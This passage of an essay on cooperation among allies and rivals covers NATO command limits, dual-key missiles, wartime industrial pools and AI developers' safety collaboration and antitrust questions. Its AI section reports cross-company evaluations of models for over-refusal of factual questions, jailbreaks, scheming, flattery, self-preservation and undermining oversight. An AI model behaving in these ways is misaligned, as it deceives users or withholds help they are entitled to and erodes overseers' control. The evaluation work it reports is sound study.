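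Governments can transfer different degrees of authority. Under operational command, SACEUR can use a force anywhere in his assigned area. Under operational control, he can use it only within the strategic plan that the Council approved, and he normally has to keep the unit together. A weaker form, coordinating authority, lets a commander require others to consult him, but he cannot compel them to agree.

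The soldiers remain under their own country's full command, including for discipline and administration. Suppose Norway lends a battalion under operational control to guard a port for six months. SACEUR can delegate that authority to a German general, who can assign the battalion its tasks at the port. He can't send it to another operation, split it among other units without Norway's agreement, or court-martial its colonel. If he asks for something outside the terms, the colonel refers the request to the Norwegian government.

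SACEUR has always been an American, and he also commands US forces in Europe. Combining the two posts lets the United States put its troops under NATO command without placing them under a foreigner, and gives the Europeans a commander with direct access to the alliance's strongest army. But he also answers to two sets of superiors, who may want different things.

Europeans are taking over more of the posts beneath NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). NATO (2026) announced in February that European officers would lead all three joint force commands, the headquarters that run operations in a crisis. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Americans then led two of them, in Norfolk, Virginia, and in Naples. The United States will keep the post of SACEUR and add the maritime command to the land and air commands it already leads. A paper from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026)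 argued a month before the announcement that command should move to Europeans only as fast as their forces grow stronger. Otherwise, a European general would hold a command he couldn't exercise without American aircraft and intelligence.

### Pristina airfield

The best-known refusal of a NATO order came in June 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war. Russian troops, who had no agreed place in the peacekeeping force, raced to Pristina airfield. General Wesley Clark, the American who was NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, wanted the force's British commander, Lieutenant-General Sir Michael Jackson, to act against them, but Jackson refused.

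Press accounts disagree about what Clark ordered. The Independent reported that he wanted an air assault team to seize the airfield before the Russians got there, while a 25th-anniversary article in Prishtina Insight describes an order to evict them. Both report that Jackson replied that he would not start the Third World War for Clark.

According to The Spectator (1999), Jackson "did not exactly refuse" but told Clark that the national commanders were playing their red cards. A red card is a contributing country's right, held by an officer on the spot, to keep its troops out of a particular operation. The French played theirs, then the Americans, and finally the British. Clark asked Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command, for helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington.

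Clark and Jackson both sought political support, but only Jackson got it, according to a Newsweek report cited by The Independent. Clark's American post therefore didn't help him. If The Spectator is right, several governments withheld their own troops and SACEUR had no power to override them, so the incident was less a British general's disobedience than the system working as usual. The dispute ended quickly because the governments were willing to answer quickly. If Washington had supported Clark and London had supported Jackson, NATO would have had no procedure for choosing between them.

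### National caveats in Afghanistan

A red card lets a government refuse one operation. A national caveat is a standing limit that the government usually announces beforehand but sometimes does not disclose. Caveats became a serious problem in the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan.

The most detailed research is by the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald, whose *Comparing Caveats* (2012) drew on about 85 interviews with officers and officials. They cite NATO generals who put the number of known caveats at 50 to 80. Nobody has counted the unwritten ones. Commanders had kept spreadsheets of each contingent's declared limits since the Bosnian operations of the 1990s, according to their earlier conference paper (Auerswald and Saideman, in *NATO at War* (2009)), but undeclared caveats, which one senior officer called "insidious", could surface in the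 middle of a crisis.

Some caveats restricted where troops could go. German troops could leave the relatively quiet north only with their defence minister's permission, so when an Afghan battalion they were training moved south to fight, the trainers stayed behind. Other caveats restricted what troops could do. At least one country's soldiers couldn't deploy at night, another's couldn't serve beside the troops of a historical rival, and one ally wouldn't carry Afghans in its helicopters even if they were injured.

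At a summit in Riga in 2006, governments that restricted where their troops could serve agreed that NATO could send those troops anywhere in an emergency. Nobody had defined an emergency, so commanders still couldn't plan on having them.

Canada's early rules in Afghanistan show how needing approval from home could delay operations. In 2004 its contingent needed Ottawa's approval before any operation that might carry a higher degree of risk, and the answer sometimes took 24 hours or more. On a few occasions the Canadian general in charge of NATO's Kabul effort had to find another country's troops while he waited for permission to use his own. General Rick Hillier, a Canadian who commanded all of ISAF, had to call Ottawa if he wanted to overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent, which he nicknamed "CAN'T BAT", a pun on NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion.

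Saideman and Auerswald expected coalition governments to impose more caveats, because the partner least keen on a mission can demand conditions for its support. They rated the 16 countries with the largest contingents at the end of 2009:

| Type of government | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose | Medium, then loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition (8 countries) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Presidential, single-party or minority (8 countries) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

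The pattern fits their theory, but sixteen cases are too few for precise conclusions. The rules were often secret, so the ratings are partly based on interviews and press reports. Turkey's place in the table is also questionable, because it counts as a coalition government although one party had governed it since 2002, before the study's main period. If Turkey moved to the second row, each row would have three countries with tight caveats.

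Their case studies are more persuasive. Canada loosened its rules in 2005, when Hillier became head of its armed forces. A scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death, had made his predecessor cautious. Hillier had been frustrated for years by tight rules in the Balkans and elsewhere. France kept its regular troops around Kabul under President Jacques Chirac and moved a battalion to a more dangerous province after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced him in 2007. In Germany, parliament had to renew the mission every year, and the main caveats remained through several changes of governing coalition.

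The study also tested other explanations. Public opinion predicted little. Only 21 per cent of Poles and 35 per cent of Britons supported the war, yet both countries had loose caveats, while Germany had tight ones with 38 per cent support. The threat of terrorism did not explain the differences either. Spain kept tight caveats after bombers killed 191 people in Madrid, while Poland had loose ones without any comparable attack. National military culture probably matters in Germany, but it changes too slowly to explain the changes in Canada and France.

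### Are caveats the price of participation?

A government that needs a reluctant party's votes may be able to send troops only with conditions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* defines caveats as the conditions on which a nation agrees to contribute. On this view, a commander who complains about restricted troops is comparing them with unrestricted troops that no government offered.

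Germany's conduct supports the argument. When NATO changed ISAF's rules to allow more offensive operations, Germany could have blocked the change in the Council, which would have limited the whole force. Instead, it let the change through and recorded a caveat that its own soldiers would not take part. Lloyd George made much the same case to Orlando in 1918, when he presented the right of appeal as a reason to accept Foch.

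Caveats leave other members with more of the danger and the fighting, however. General John Craddock, then SACEUR, said that caveats increased the risk to every soldier in Afghanistan. Contingents with few limits went where the fighting was, and the United States nearly doubled its force in 2009, partly because others could do so little. Officers called the most restricted contingents "rations consumers". Those countries also lost some influence. Saideman and Auerswald found that influence within ISAF depended on a contingent's flexibility as well as its size, and that Canada seemed to have more say than Germany with fewer troops.

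Not every caveat was necessary for a country to take part. Canada and France removed many of theirs and stayed in the war. The argument that caveats made participation possible holds best for governments like the Dutch one, which fell in 2010 in a dispute over the mission. An ally can't easily tell from outside whether a government needs a caveat or only prefers it, and the government has a strong incentive to describe a preference as a political necessity.

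Saideman (2009) thought caveats showed that NATO's members disagreed so deeply about using force that they were unlikely to agree on another distant operation soon. But NATO went to war in Libya in 2011, and many members stayed out of the combat. The freedom to abstain may have made agreement easier than he expected.

Each additional consent still adds delay. Suppose a commander needs five contingents, and each has an 80 per cent chance of getting an answer from its capital within an hour. If the capitals decide independently, the chance that all five have answered by then is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With two contingents it is 64 per cent. A commander in a hurry will therefore use the few contingents that don't have to ask their capitals, as Hillier often did, and those contingents will take more of the casualties.

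Governments can shorten the delay and keep their protection if they decide in advance what their commander may do. Canada's commander in 2006 could act freely within a written directive and only had to notify his superiors of planned operations. He said he never reached the limits of his authority. The Canadian government could still change the directive or recall him, but it no longer had to approve each operation while the enemy was moving.

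### Two keys for one missile

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had 60 American-built Thor missiles under dual-key control, so they could be used only if both countries authorised it. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Requiring both could delay a launch, but with nuclear weapons an hour's delay may be preferable to a mistake. The Americans had first wanted their own servicemen to man the sites, which was politically awkward for the British government. The two governments then agreed that Royal Air Force crews would operate the missiles while the warheads stayed under American control, as the McMahon Act, an American law, required (Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*).

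Britain owned the Thor missiles and controlled their launch, while the United States kept the warheads. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike with the missiles. The arrangement needed no arbitrator because a disagreement left the missiles unusable. That is reassuring to a government that fears being dragged into a war, but less so to one that relies on the missiles to deter an attack, since an enemy might hope that the two governments would disagree.

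Twigg and Scott (2000), who used archives and the testimony of RAF officers, found that the Thor missiles in Britain stood at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Needing two keys evidently didn't prevent preparation. They also found that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was inclined to use the missiles in diplomacy to avoid escalation, but that the missiles played no diplomatic role. Britain's key let it veto a Thor launch but gave it no corresponding influence over how Washington handled the crisis.

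The prime minister decided whether to assign British nuclear weapons to NATO, but after that, according to Gower (2020), some authority to release tactical weapons could pass to NATO commanders. This resembles the transfer of a battalion, in which a government consents at the start and commanders have discretion afterwards. Thor missiles, by contrast, required both countries' consent at the moment of use.

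A physical lock also differs from a promise to consult. Under the wartime Quebec Agreement, Britain had a right of consent over the atomic bomb, but only on paper. The question of British control arose again when the United States planned to station cruise missiles in Britain. In Hansard's *Cruise Missiles*, a member of parliament asked whether British personnel would control a "physical and effective blocking device". Francis Pym, the defence secretary, answered that the United States would own and operate the missiles without a dual key, but that the two governments would decide jointly on any use of the British bases in an emergency.

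| Arrangement | What one government can stop | What enforces the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Foch's command | Its own army's part in a plan | The army obeys its own government |
| Combined Chiefs of Staff | A joint decision | The rule of mutual agreement |
| North Atlantic Council | A NATO operation | The rule of consensus |
| Red card or national caveat | Its own contingent's part | The troops obey their own officers |
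| Cruise missiles in Britain | Use of the British bases | An American promise |
| Thor | The launch or the arming of the warhead | The key that its own officer holds |

A red card is formally a procedure, but it is nearly as strong as a lock because the objecting government's own people would have to carry out the order. Britain's say over cruise missiles was weaker, since American crews could physically have launched them without British help. The United States might well have kept its promise, because breaking it would have put all its other base agreements at risk. But that penalty would have come after the launch, when it might no longer have mattered.

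A physical veto costs more than a promised one. In 1983 Lord Kennet asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost for cruise missiles. Lord Belstead, replying for the government (Hansard, 1983), said that Britain had owned and manned the Thor missiles and paid nearly all the cost of running them. He then estimated what it would cost Britain to provide all 160 cruise missiles itself. Kennet had asked only about a way to stop a launch, but the government treated a second key as something that came with buying the weapon.

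## How rival companies share while they compete

Companies that share with rivals risk losing customers, which Britain didn't have to fear when it let American codebreakers into Bletchley Park. If Alder explains to its rival Birch how it trained its model, Birch may build a better one and win over Alder's customers. Competition law adds a difficulty that allied governments don't face, because rivals can also use an agreement to raise prices or hold back new products.

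A company loses less by sharing some kinds of knowledge than others. Suppose Alder has a training method that saves it $10 million a year. If Alder shares the method with its rival Birch, it keeps the saving, but Birch can cut its prices and take $4 million of Alder's profit. Alder will therefore share only if it expects something worth more than $4 million in return. Alder would lose much less by warning Birch that hackers have found a way past both companies' filters, since Birch can hardly win customers by fixing the same flaw.

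### Rubber made to one recipe

The American companies that knew how to make synthetic rubber competed with each other and disagreed over patents. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to a German process, while the big tyre makers had been developing their own rubbers. On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber agreed to share patents and technical information under the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal agency. Early in 1942, Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about 90 per cent of America's natural rubber.

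Standard gave up more the following March, when it agreed to license its synthetic rubber patents without royalties for the rest of the war. The agreement settled a Justice Department accusation that Standard had conspired with IG Farben, the German chemical company that developed the process, so antitrust enforcement helped create this pool.

The companies settled on a common recipe, about three parts butadiene to one part styrene, so that any tyre factory could use rubber from any plant. The government paid about $700 million for some 50 plants, which it owned and the companies ran for a fee. It also bought the plants' output. In September 1942 a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch criticised the programme's confused management, and Roosevelt put a single rubber director in charge.

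The four tyre makers' first plants produced 2,241 tons in 1942, according to the American Chemical Society's history of the US synthetic rubber programme. By 1945 the country was making about 920,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from sharing, because the government also supplied the money and steel and guaranteed to buy the rubber. That guarantee made sharing much safer, because no company could lose a rubber customer to another while the government bought everything they made.

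The pool was less successful at producing inventions. The government spent about $56 million on rubber research in company and university laboratories between 1943 and 1955 and shared the findings among the participants. The economist Robert Solo argued in *Research and Development in the Synthetic Rubber Industry* (1954) that these sharing rules weakened the companies' incentive to innovate.

Two later inventions fit his argument. Around 1950, General Tire, which ran a government plant, used its own money to develop and patent a way to make rubber go further by adding cheap oil. In 1954, Goodrich announced a synthetic version of natural rubber, also developed through private research. Peter Morris's history *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (1989) gives the government's research more credit for basic science than for breakthroughs. The companies had shared what they needed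 to make a known product, but once they expected to compete again, they had good reason to keep their newest ideas to themselves. The government sold the plants to private companies in 1955.

### SEMATECH and the machines everyone needed

Fourteen American chipmakers, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing the world market to Japan. The members had no guaranteed buyer and kept competing with one another throughout. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together contributed roughly the same.

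Each SEMATECH member owed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller company that did not join, complained that SEMATECH served the large companies.

Member companies lent the consortium more than half of its roughly 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years. These employees took what they learned back to their companies, as the founders intended. The consortium generally held the rights to the results of its own research, and members could use them royalty-free.

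SEMATECH's founders had planned to develop manufacturing processes together. IBM and AT&T each contributed a process for making a memory chip, but members were reluctant to reveal their best methods because much of a chipmaker's advantage lies in how it makes its chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, describe how the consortium turned instead to its members' equipment suppliers. A better etching machine helps every chipmaker, and a chipmaker can tell the supplier what is wrong with the old one without explaining its own process to a rival.

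This change caused problems. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, partly because they had wanted SEMATECH to work on manufacturing processes, and Harris left a year later. SEMATECH's early contracts also gave members priority in buying some of the new machines, so Cypress, which was not a member, had to wait for equipment that public money had helped to develop. SEMATECH later dropped these restrictions. It also spent heavily on GCA, a struggling company that made machines for printing circuits onto chips. GCA's owner closed it in 1993.

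American chipmakers overtook the Japanese in world sales at about the same time. Supporters credited SEMATECH, but a trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition in memory chips and growing demand for Intel's processors also helped.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members of the SEMATECH consortium with other chipmakers to measure its effect on research spending. Members should have spent more if SEMATECH committed them to work they would otherwise have left to others, and less if it spared them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow found that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without the consortium. They took this as evidence of sharing, and suggested that the companies might have paid for SEMATECH themselves. The drop could also reflect some free-riding, because a member that cut its own research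 and relied on everyone else's would also spend less.

### What AI developers tell each other

AI developers have started by sharing the knowledge they lose least by giving away. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Under the agreement, a member that finds a way past safeguards used by several companies can warn the others.

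The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very little is public about how it works. Outsiders can't tell how much members share, and members can't detect withholding by one another any better than intelligence allies can. Felstead argues that direct agreements between two developers could go further than the Forum, with binding commitments, joint testing and shared computers for safety work.

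The developers also have a common opponent, as the chipmakers did. By April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Asked about this cooperation in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his staff monitored it. A list of accounts used to copy models is much like a list of hackers' addresses, but it also protects the companies' revenue.

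### Testing a rival's model

Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond sharing warnings in June and July 2025, when they tested each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the ordinary developer interface, and neither received the other's weights or training methods.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

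- On conflicting instructions, the Claude models did well at obeying their developer over a user who tried to override it.
- On jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, they did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors.
- On scheming, or deceiving the user in pursuit of a hidden goal, results varied between models, and letting a model reason for longer did not always help.

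Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and efforts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Most of the models from both companies flattered users to some degree.

Anthropic published a result favourable to its main competitor, but the comparison is rough. Each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew those models better, so a model could do badly because the tester did not know how to set it up. By the time the results came out in late August, both companies had released newer models. Customers could take the results as a warning, but the tests came too late to affect the release of any model they covered.

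Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each developer would have time to fix the problems its rivals found, but those rivals would also see its product, perhaps weeks before launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a more modest, binding agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models through the developer interface and retain none of the other's data, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* reports that the proposal excluded unreleased models, that the talks took place earlier in 2026, and that it was unclear whether the companies had concluded a deal. Other outlets described the negotiations as still under way in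 September. All of these accounts relied on one report in *The Information*, so they don't corroborate one another.

Since anyone can buy access to a commercial model, such a contract would be valuable mainly for what it permits. Each company could attack the other's model without losing its account, and would have a legal claim if the other kept the results of its attacks to train its own model. A breach would be harder to prove, since engineers can remember what they learned without keeping any files.

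### Evaluators with a staff pass

An outside evaluator can reassure rivals without letting them see each other's work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) and proposed such evaluators as the first step. Anthropic committed to giving them "permanent, employee-level access", according to his post, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

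Amodei had in mind organisations such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that they would see a developer's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Outsiders learn much less by querying a finished model. An evaluator with this access could notice, for instance, that engineers had switched off a monitoring system during training. OpenAI's November contracts with outside assessors fall short of the pledge because one team is due to stay for only four months and OpenAI can ask for redactions.

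Anthropic has also tried to turn the practice into law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company's draft bill would require regular independent evaluation by organisations registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to please its client. The bill's reporting duty is a stronger safeguard because an evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours, even if the developer objected.

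### A standards body without a government behind it

If each developer picks its own evaluator and tests, competitors can't easily compare the results. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a mostly industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

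The proposed organization is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists its planned tasks in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, again relying on *The Information*'s reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should fulfill their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to do enough.

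Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government involved. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

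SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor, which weakens the comparison with FINRA. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels can't simply keep trading with the public, whereas a developer that disliked a SAFA verdict could leave. SAFA could still have some influence if customers or insurers insisted on its approval.

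Membership is also in dispute. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They would then have to meet standards written by three of their competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere stands to gain commercially from this criticism, but the three companies also stand to gain from writing the rules.

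SAFA was still a plan in the latest detailed accounts. In late September the working group was discussing a chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers, and had not yet approached everyone on its list. On 20 October, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described six companies working on different versions of voluntary self-regulation. The White House had meanwhile announced that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", so the companies may not be able to decide everything themselves.

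### Do rivals need a waiver to talk about safety?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason for it. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. A safety justification isn't enough to make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

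Amodei's second step was for developers to coordinate with each other, and he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". One argument for a waiver is that legal uncertainty can prevent useful cooperation, since, as Felstead points out, fear of a lawsuit may deter companies even if they would win. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, also lapsed in 2024.

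The other argument is that a developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each might agree to wait only if the others promise to wait too. But such a promise is close to what the law forbids most strictly. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he found it deeply suspicious for companies to seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation makes it expensive to enter the market, and an exemption would let those already inside cooperate. He called the combination "moat-digging" but said this was his personal opinion.

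Ferguson told an audience in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), and he saw the nearly weekly releases as a sign of health. Amodei sees danger in a similar pace. They disagree more about whether fast releases are good for the public than about competition law.

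Other officials doubted that the companies needed a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, pointed to a 2014 statement that lets companies exchange technical information about cyberattacks. His office was considering an update for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said on 17 September no frontier developer had asked for a meeting. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought the safety talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver.

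Much of this argument is about two different activities. Sharing a newly found flaw is probably legal already, and Woodward and Lehane have the better case on that point. It is less clear whether developers can legally agree on when to release a model or how much to spend on training the next one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates. A waiver limited to "conversations" might not settle them either, because developers who only talk about slowing down are still free to go ahead.

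Dividing access to a model could raise the same problem. If Alder and Birch agree that one gets 30 searches at a time and the other 40, they have also limited how much each can sell. A court would probably be more lenient if the searches were for fixing hospital software than if they were for paying customers. If the agreement shuts out other developers, they could also sue.

The form of protection matters as much as its subject:

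| Form of protection | Who grants it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Congress | Can stop lawsuits by the government, the states and private parties, as far as its text reaches |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Already in force | Makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research, and limits damages if the companies register it |
| Published guidance | The FTC and the Justice Department | States how the agencies will use their own discretion; courts may find it persuasive |
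| Business review letter | The Justice Department | States whether it currently intends to challenge one described plan |

SEMATECH relied on the 1984 version of that act. The act suits joint research better than a joint delay, and Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Agencies can issue guidance faster than legislators can pass a statute, but guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can normally recover three times their damages if they show harm from an illegal agreement.

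The wartime penicillin programme is an example of a narrow clearance. The head of the War Production Board could protect companies from antitrust prosecution by certifying, after consulting the attorney general, that a particular joint action was necessary for the war. Penicillin makers received clearance to exchange technical information about production. An official outside the industry therefore decided which exchanges to protect, which would answer part of Ferguson's objection if the official could judge the companies' claims about risk.

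The developers may want a broader exemption. Senators had at one point secured a limited one for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By 7 October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown would need special protection.

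The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal is partly a response to China, whose open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the platform Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

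The trade would give smaller companies models to build on, which makes it harder to argue that the waiver shields large companies from competition. But the published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to release, and not so capable that they undercut their makers' own products. The institute accepts that this range is narrow. If an evaluator makes a mistake, nobody can take back the published weights. The trade also ties safety cooperation to an unrelated business decision, so a developer that refuses to publish weights would lose the protection for its safety talks.

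## What happens when one party cuts the others off

A developer can end a rival's access to AI systems it hosts in minutes. The damage depends on who can order the cut-off, how much warning the others get and what they can keep using afterwards. The fullest historical case is nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb in 1943, but the Americans ended most of the exchange after the war, and close cooperation did not resume until 1958.

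### A pool with no exit clause

Britain was ahead at first. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and in October Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two countries' work or running it jointly. Churchill took until December to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. By the following summer the American project had overtaken the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early lead was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should use it quickly.

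The United States first cut Britain off from its atomic bomb research in the winter of 1942–43. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought his country was doing 90 per cent of the work and saw little reason to share. In December 1942 Roosevelt limited the exchange to what Britain could use during the war. Britain retaliated by withholding its scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials estimated that building a bomb without the Americans would take about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and decided to ask for American help again. By March 1943 the Americans had also concluded that a few British scientists would be useful enough to justify sharing secrets with them.

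Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Neither country could give information to outsiders unless both agreed. Because the United States was paying for most of the work, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

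The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. It approved the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant, but the governments could overrule it. Its members and their technical advisers had access to all information about the project. Other scientists could exchange ideas freely only with people working on the same part of it. The committee had to approve special arrangements for sharing information about designing and running large plants, which Britain would need for a bomb of its own.

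The consent clauses worked during the war. On 4 July 1945 Britain formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The ban on telling outsiders also held. Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France in return for patents, but broke the promise when the United States and Canada objected.

But the agreement set no end date and gave no procedure for leaving. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Under those terms neither country could leave without the other's permission, but the promise depended heavily on Roosevelt, who died seven months later. Hardly any of his advisers knew about it, and someone had misfiled the American copy among his papers.

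### How the exchange ended

In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, reports that they soon disagreed about what this meant. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to help with its plants because it had given up its own project during the war. Truman replied that he had promised only basic science, and that nobody had told him the phrase covered plants for making plutonium.

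The Combined Policy Committee existed partly to settle such questions, but it couldn't settle this one. Its American members worried that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations and might disrupt talks there on international control of atomic energy. They also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Attlee asked Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, for support, but *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reports that King declined. The Canadian embassy avoided the question in a letter saying that Canada had always kept the Americans fully informed.

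Congress then ended most of the exchange by law. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act) on 1 August 1946. From the start of 1947, it barred officials from giving secret nuclear data to any foreign country, including allies. Congress had a real security concern, because police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, while it was debating the bill. But Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which one of its committees first heard of in May 1947, so the agreement's secret promise to Britain could not influence its decision.

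British scientists lost access even to papers they had recently written. But they remembered a great deal, since four members of the British mission had led groups at Los Alamos. On 8 January 1947, a week after the act took effect, British ministers decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952. The wartime knowledge helped, although it had serious gaps, such as how to work with plutonium metal.

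Britain also held uranium. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it needed and the United States with too little. About 1,900 tons of jointly controlled ore sat at a plant in Lancashire. According to Arneson, this brought the Americans back to negotiations in late 1947. In the settlement of January 1948, known as the *Modus Vivendi*, the United States got most of the available ore. Britain got exchanges in nine technical areas, as far as American law allowed, and gave up its say over the use of the bomb. The ore gave Britain some bargaining power, but not enough to restore the earlier exchange while that law remained in force.

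### The agreement of 1958

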